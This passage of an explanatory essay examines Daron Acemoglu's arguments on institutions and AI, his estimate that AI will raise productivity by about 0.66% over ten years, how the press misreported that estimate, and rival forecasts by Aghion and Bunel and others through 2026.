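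Johnson's counterexample was again Henry Ford's factories, which created new tasks as well as automating old ones. He warned that automation without new tasks would bring "a lot of unemployment, a lot of deskilling" and push many people towards the bottom of the labour market, including in rich countries. One slide shows a combine harvester, "soon entirely run by AI", under a heading about excessive automation shrinking the middle class and undermining democracy. The harvester is an odd choice, since most farm jobs disappeared long before AI, and many of the workers found better jobs elsewhere. In the published lecture he is less certain, and asks whether countries with inclusive institutions can build pro-worker AI or whether AI will make deliberative democracy harder to sustain.

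In his slides for *Paths towards the Periphery* (2024), which do not mention AI, Robinson argued that power only partly explains why poor countries have the institutions they have. In a saying of Confucius, an upright son covers up for a father who has stolen a sheep. A society that puts family before the law in this way lacks the rule of law because of its principles, so reformers there face a different task from those in a country where companies dodge the rules.

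In the written version, *Paths to the Periphery* (2025), Robinson says that disease and population density in colonial times account for only about 30% of the variation in economic institutions. Acemoglu, using different data, thinks 41% of the variation among former colonies may have colonial roots. By either estimate, most of the variation has other causes, even in the case the three laureates know best, and this bears on the parallel with AI.

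### How much the lecture proves about AI

In the statistics Acemoglu presents in his lecture, a country one point higher on the World Bank's rule-of-law index has, on average, about two and a half times the income per head. When he uses settler deaths to isolate the effect of institutions, the estimate rises to about four and a half times.

In *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that this rise is suspicious. If rich countries can afford better courts, removing that influence should make the figure smaller. DeLong sees two possible explanations and finds neither comfortable. Either prosperity makes government much worse, which contradicts what we know from history, or settler deaths from centuries ago are a better measure of what matters in modern institutions than the assessments of experts who can observe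 those institutions today.

Acemoglu could probably accept the second. He concedes that the index, like all broad measures of its kind, is open to criticism, and a noisy measure makes a simple correlation look weaker than the true relationship. But an index that noisy would be a poor guide to which present-day institutions matter for AI.

The part of the lecture about AI contains no data on AI. The evidence on wages comes from earlier digital technology, and the two futures are assumptions. In his note to the published diagram, Acemoglu writes that it "assumes" that excessive automation leads to the inner curve. The diagram makes his view clear and consistent, but it does not show how likely either future is.

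Others doubt that governments can choose between such futures. Advisor Perspectives' *The Folly of Trying to Control Technology* (2023), a largely favourable review of *Power and Progress*, called the idea of reining in technological change through government action "flat-out wrong". In a talk on the book, which he wrote with Johnson, Acemoglu replied that asking whether to prevent harmful innovations is the wrong question, because he wants to redirect technology, not stop it. This answers the charge that he is against progress, but it does not show that officials can tell in advance which direction is good.

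A better argument against steering AI comes from Acemoglu's own equations. In the published lecture, he shows that if nothing has yet distorted the choice of technology, it is more efficient to let that choice maximise output and then redistribute the proceeds with lump-sum taxes, which take a fixed amount whatever people do.

His framework also supplies a reply. Real governments have few taxes of that kind, and a powerful elite may block them. The choice of technology may also already be distorted by subsidies to capital-heavy technology and by researchers' priorities, and the equations include a term for each. Equal tax rates on labour and equipment, which he had long proposed, would deal with the subsidies, but it is much harder to see what a government could do about researchers' priorities.

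Acemoglu calls the framework "still embryonic". He says its account of norms and ideology needs the most work, because the major questions there still lack a formal model or econometric evidence. The most alarming part of his argument about AI therefore has the least support, because ideology is his main reason for fearing that society will end up on the inner curve.

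## Press interviews and the estimate of small economic gains

Acemoglu's April 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimated how much AI would add to the economy, a figure his prize lecture did not give. The estimate was so far below most other forecasts that he was known as a sceptic well before he won the prize. The prize gave editors a new reason to print his views on AI, but some of what they printed was older than it appeared.

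### Old interviews under a new title

News reports on 14 October led with institutions and democracy. The same day, two outlets reissued older material on technology and introduced Acemoglu as a laureate. One was The Ink, an American newsletter, which reran an interview as *Brand-new Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu on how democracy can prevail* (2024). The interview covers how Kamala Harris could make the case for democracy to working people, so it probably dates from her presidential campaign a few months earlier. In it, Acemoglu describes his position on technology as "a cautious, conditional optimism".

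The talk on automation that Acemoglu gave in November 2020 also reappeared that day, under a photograph of the prize announcement. In the talk, he said that a handful of large companies already controlled AI. He cited a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that big American technology firms and a few Chinese ones accounted for two-thirds of spending on AI. This evidence predated ChatGPT by two years and did not describe the AI of 2024, but he still held a similar opinion and told the Economics Observatory much the same thing on the day of the prize.

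His best-known interview on the subject, Wittenstein's *MIT economist says AI can do only 5% of jobs* (2024), also predates the award. According to a notice from MIT's Stone Center, *Bloomberg* (2024), Bloomberg published it on 2 October and Business Insider reprinted it. Acemoglu predicted that "a lot of money is going to get wasted" and described three ways the boom might go. In the mildest, the hype cools slowly and companies invest in modest uses of AI. In the second, enthusiasm builds for another year or so and then technology shares crash. In the third, the mania lasts for years, and companies cut large numbers of jobs without knowing what they will do with AI, then scramble to rehire people when AI disappoints. He expected some combination of the second and third.

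### How the estimate works

The estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that lets economists add up small improvements across an economy. If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same labour and capital. Acemoglu therefore needed the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years and the average saving on those tasks. He calculated each from two other numbers, listed in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

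The sum is easiest to follow with $100 of American output:

- Tasks worth about $20 are exposed to AI, meaning that it could make them much quicker. This figure comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.
- Firms will find AI profitable for 23% of those tasks, which leaves $4.60. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, the use of software to interpret images.
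- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of those tasks, or $2.46.
- AI saves 27% of that labour cost, or about 66 cents. This is an average from experiments with customer service agents and with office writing.

Acemoglu's headline estimate is that AI will increase total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Reporters usually give a short form of the calculation, which multiplies 4.6% of tasks by an average saving of 14.4%. The April draft had a slightly higher ceiling of 0.71%, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows. The formula gives 0.71% if labour's share of the cost is 57%.

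He thought even this estimate was too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for a machine to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. When he allowed for these harder tasks, his estimate fell to about 0.53%.

GDP would rise by more than productivity because firms would also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) estimates a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. The American economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so ten years of AI would add the equivalent of four to seven months of normal growth.

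In the final version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), he states that the method works so long as AI affects the economy by making existing tasks cheaper or more productive. The method does not easily account for new products or scientific discoveries.

### Five per cent of tasks, jobs or the economy

Journalists rounded 4.6% up to 5% but differed on what the figure measured. MIT Sloan correctly reported that AI could profitably perform about 5% of tasks. Shibu's *AI Isn't 'Revolutionary Change,' and Its Benefits Are 'Exaggerated,' Says MIT Economist* (August 2024) gave the figure as less than 5% of "human jobs". Wittenstein, paraphrasing Acemoglu's calculation, wrote that 5% of jobs were ripe for AI to take over "or at least heavily aid". Even the notice from the Stone Center, Acemoglu's own research centre, referred to 5% of jobs. Acemoglu himself told MIT in December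 that office jobs such as summarising data and recognising patterns were "about 5 percent of the economy".

Suppose 100 workers each do 20 tasks of equal value. AI could take one task from each of them, and they might all keep their jobs. Or it could take all 20 tasks from five of them, leaving those five with nothing to do. AI takes 5% of the tasks in both cases, and the productivity gain is the same, so the formula can't be used to estimate how many people will be out of work.

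"The economy" is a better paraphrase than "jobs" because the formula weights tasks by their share of GDP. The headline "AI can do only 5% of jobs" is also misleading because the 5% is an estimate of what firms will find worthwhile to do with AI. Acemoglu calculates that AI could help with 20% of the work.

### Small gains and large harms

In the December interview with MIT, Acemoglu thought most companies in the United States would be "doing more or less the same things" in 2030, and there would still be journalists, financial analysts and human resources employees. He said AI was going in "the wrong direction", with too much automation and too little effort to give workers expertise and information.

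He blamed hype for much of this. Investors believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, was close. Their money pushed the industry towards that goal, and other businesses bought AI before they knew what to do with it. Acemoglu compared changing course to making a 180-degree turn at 200 miles an hour.

Acemoglu wanted slower adoption of AI and had a model to support this view. With Todd Lensman, a doctoral student at MIT, he had shown that if a technology's social damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, starting cautiously and speeding up later. This argument doesn't quite fit his forecast of small gains, because the model's case for caution is strongest when the technology is powerful. However, if he is right that the gains will be small, society loses little by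 waiting for them.

Fast Company Middle East's *Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is solving the wrong problems*, a profile published after the prize, calls him one of AI's most prominent "hype-busters". He denied being a pessimist, as he had to Bloomberg. He was annoyed by claims that lawyers were finished because ChatGPT had passed the bar exam, and by the pressure such claims put on chief executives to use AI for something, no matter what. He was also working on AI tools that did not need expensive language models, including one that would give lawyers better information so that they could reach better settlements.

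He sounded more alarmed on 23 December in Times Higher Education's *Nobelist Daron Acemoglu* (2024), saying AI would "wreak havoc in many industries" and lead to "pervasive manipulation of consumers and citizens". The magazine noted that his calls for AI regulation and heavy taxes on social media put him at odds with right-leaning American economists. Acemoglu said a vocal group of economists saw any call for regulation as "a cardinal sin", and joked that if economists carried membership cards, some would try to tear his up. He thought economists had good reason to be optimistic about technology in general, but pointed to chemical and nuclear weapons as exceptions.

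Acemoglu is sceptical that AI will add much to economic growth, but calling him a sceptic of AI as a whole is misleading, because most of the harms he fears do not require AI to be very productive. A company can use AI to manipulate customers, or replace its call centre with a so-so technology, without adding much to total factor productivity.

Some of his warnings assume more capable AI than he expects. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg, for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026), that if 30 or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs, history suggested there would be revolutions. AI that takes over 5% of tasks would be unlikely to cause that much graduate unemployment by itself. His warning was conditional and is best read as a reason to hope his forecast is right.

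By October 2026, Acemoglu was calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a series of posts collected in Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). He also acknowledged that the models had impressive capabilities, but he suspected that the labs were building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, and that the systems would malfunction more as people demanded more of them.

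### The same formula with other numbers

The main objection to the estimate is that its inputs are too low. In June 2024 the French economists Philippe Aghion, who won the economics prize a year after Acemoglu, and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. Their paper, *AI and Growth*, estimates a gain about ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
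|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks for which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The estimates differ most in exposure. The 60% figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, whereas Acemoglu's source looked at the tasks themselves. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that exposed tasks' share of GDP is about the same as their share of all tasks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected impact of generative AI on future productivity growth* estimates that AI could affect 40% of labour income, midway between 60% and Acemoglu's figure.

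Aghion and Bunel's criticism of the 23% is harder to answer. The figure comes from one branch of AI and assumes current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will get no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate AI would become profitable for half of the exposed tasks within a decade. Changing the 23% to 50% would by itself raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to about 1.4%, which is still small.

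Acemoglu left out a study in which programmers became 56% more productive, on the grounds that it tested too narrow a task, while Aghion and Bunel included it.

They compared their estimate with the gains from earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. If it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it will add 0.8 points. Their estimate from the formula is slightly lower, at 0.68 points a year, with a range from 0.07, which is Acemoglu's figure, to 1.24.

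Another objection is that AI may speed up science and invention, which neither estimate includes. MIT pointed out that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the use of AI to predict the shapes of proteins, the work for which Hassabis shared the chemistry prize. Aghion and Bunel therefore suggest that their figure may be a lower bound, although they warn that a few dominant companies could hold growth back.

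Acemoglu was relaxed about criticism of his estimate. He told MIT that he had tried to be transparent about what he had included, and that it was "completely fine" for people to say the omissions were "a big deal" or the numbers too modest. He was firmer with economists who expected extra growth as displaced workers moved to more productive work, saying that such moves typically bring only small benefits. He also objected to belittling a gain of half a per cent in ten years, since "that's better than zero".

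Newer data have widened the disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's figure for exposure but replaces his 27% cost saving with a projected productivity gain of 175%, and gets about 20% over ten years. That result is much too high because it leaves out the step for profitability and treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. Producing 175% more per hour lowers the cost per unit by about 64%. With both corrections, the formula gives about 1.7%.

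In *AI Economics* (2026), Adhikari compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on how people use Anthropic's models, and finds the second roughly 16 times as large. In both, AI affects work that accounts for 18–20% of wages. But Acemoglu's estimate relies on laboratory experiments, in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. People presumably bring AI the tasks it does best, so the usage figure is probably too high for the average task. The laboratory figure is probably too low, because it comes from older models.

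### The forecast two years on

Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimates. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that he expected AI to raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.55% over the next decade, profitably automate about 5% of tasks and add 1 or 1.5% to GDP. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had become far more capable since the original paper. Digital Today reported that he told an interviewer agents were still closer to tools for particular tasks than to replacements for a whole job, such as that of an X-ray technician, who does 30 different things.

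Repeating a ten-year forecast from 2024 in 2026 moves its end from 2034 to 2036. AI is also better at the start of the new period, so the same number is in effect more pessimistic, unless progress since 2024 has not reduced the obstacles that matter.

In July 2026 Acemoglu published an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese website Huxiu (2026) reposted in translation. In it he predicts that AI will fully replace less than 5% of work in ten years, because firms need time to reorganise and AI is not yet reliable or general enough to automate whole jobs. His example is speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got little from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a badly chosen market and compatibility problems.

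This argument about adoption is reasonable, but it supports the 23% more than the 27%, which comes from experiments with 2023 chatbots and looks like the most outdated of his inputs. He also told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he thinks is far off. If so, his economic forecast depends heavily on a technical one, though his expertise is in economics.

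The same essay describes record investment in chips, data centres and start-ups. Acemoglu had thought a crash might come after another year or so, but it had not arrived.

In April, Acemoglu told an audience in Toronto that slow progress in AI was "good news if you want to actually do regulation", according to Hemmadi's *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (2026).

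Productivity statistics gave some support to Acemoglu's estimate of small gains. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder shows productivity growth of only 0.2% over the year. Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), takes this as a sign that AI will not match even the short computer boom, when growth reached about 3% a year.

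These figures show that no boom had arrived by the end of 2025. They cannot confirm Acemoglu's estimate, because an extra 0.07 points a year is far too small to detect in data that vary this much between measures. They also cannot rule out a later boom. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories had to be rebuilt around it.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), written for a research institute at Anthropic, sets out three possible paths to 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarises the main figures. In the modest scenario, firms use AI for 4% of tasks and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI. That gain is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and arrives sooner. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and GDP is 8.3% larger. In the extreme scenario,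 AI does nearly a third of tasks, GDP is 32% larger and unemployment is close to 12%.

According to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu said AI would have to automate 40% of a typical worker's tasks to make ageing countries more competitive. The extreme scenario also casts doubt on this threshold, because it suggests that an economy could be transformed well before AI reaches it.

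The model partly supports Acemoglu on faster science. Even in the extreme scenario, quicker discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

Most forecasters expect larger economic gains from AI than Acemoglu does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecast. If AI accounts for that half point, the gain is at least three times Acemoglu's estimate. However, these forecasts are opinions, and all five groups could be wrong.

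Korinek and colleagues observe that AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far, even as its use has grown quickly. These employment data are also inconclusive, because the effects could stay small or a much larger change could have just begun. In their model, almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027.
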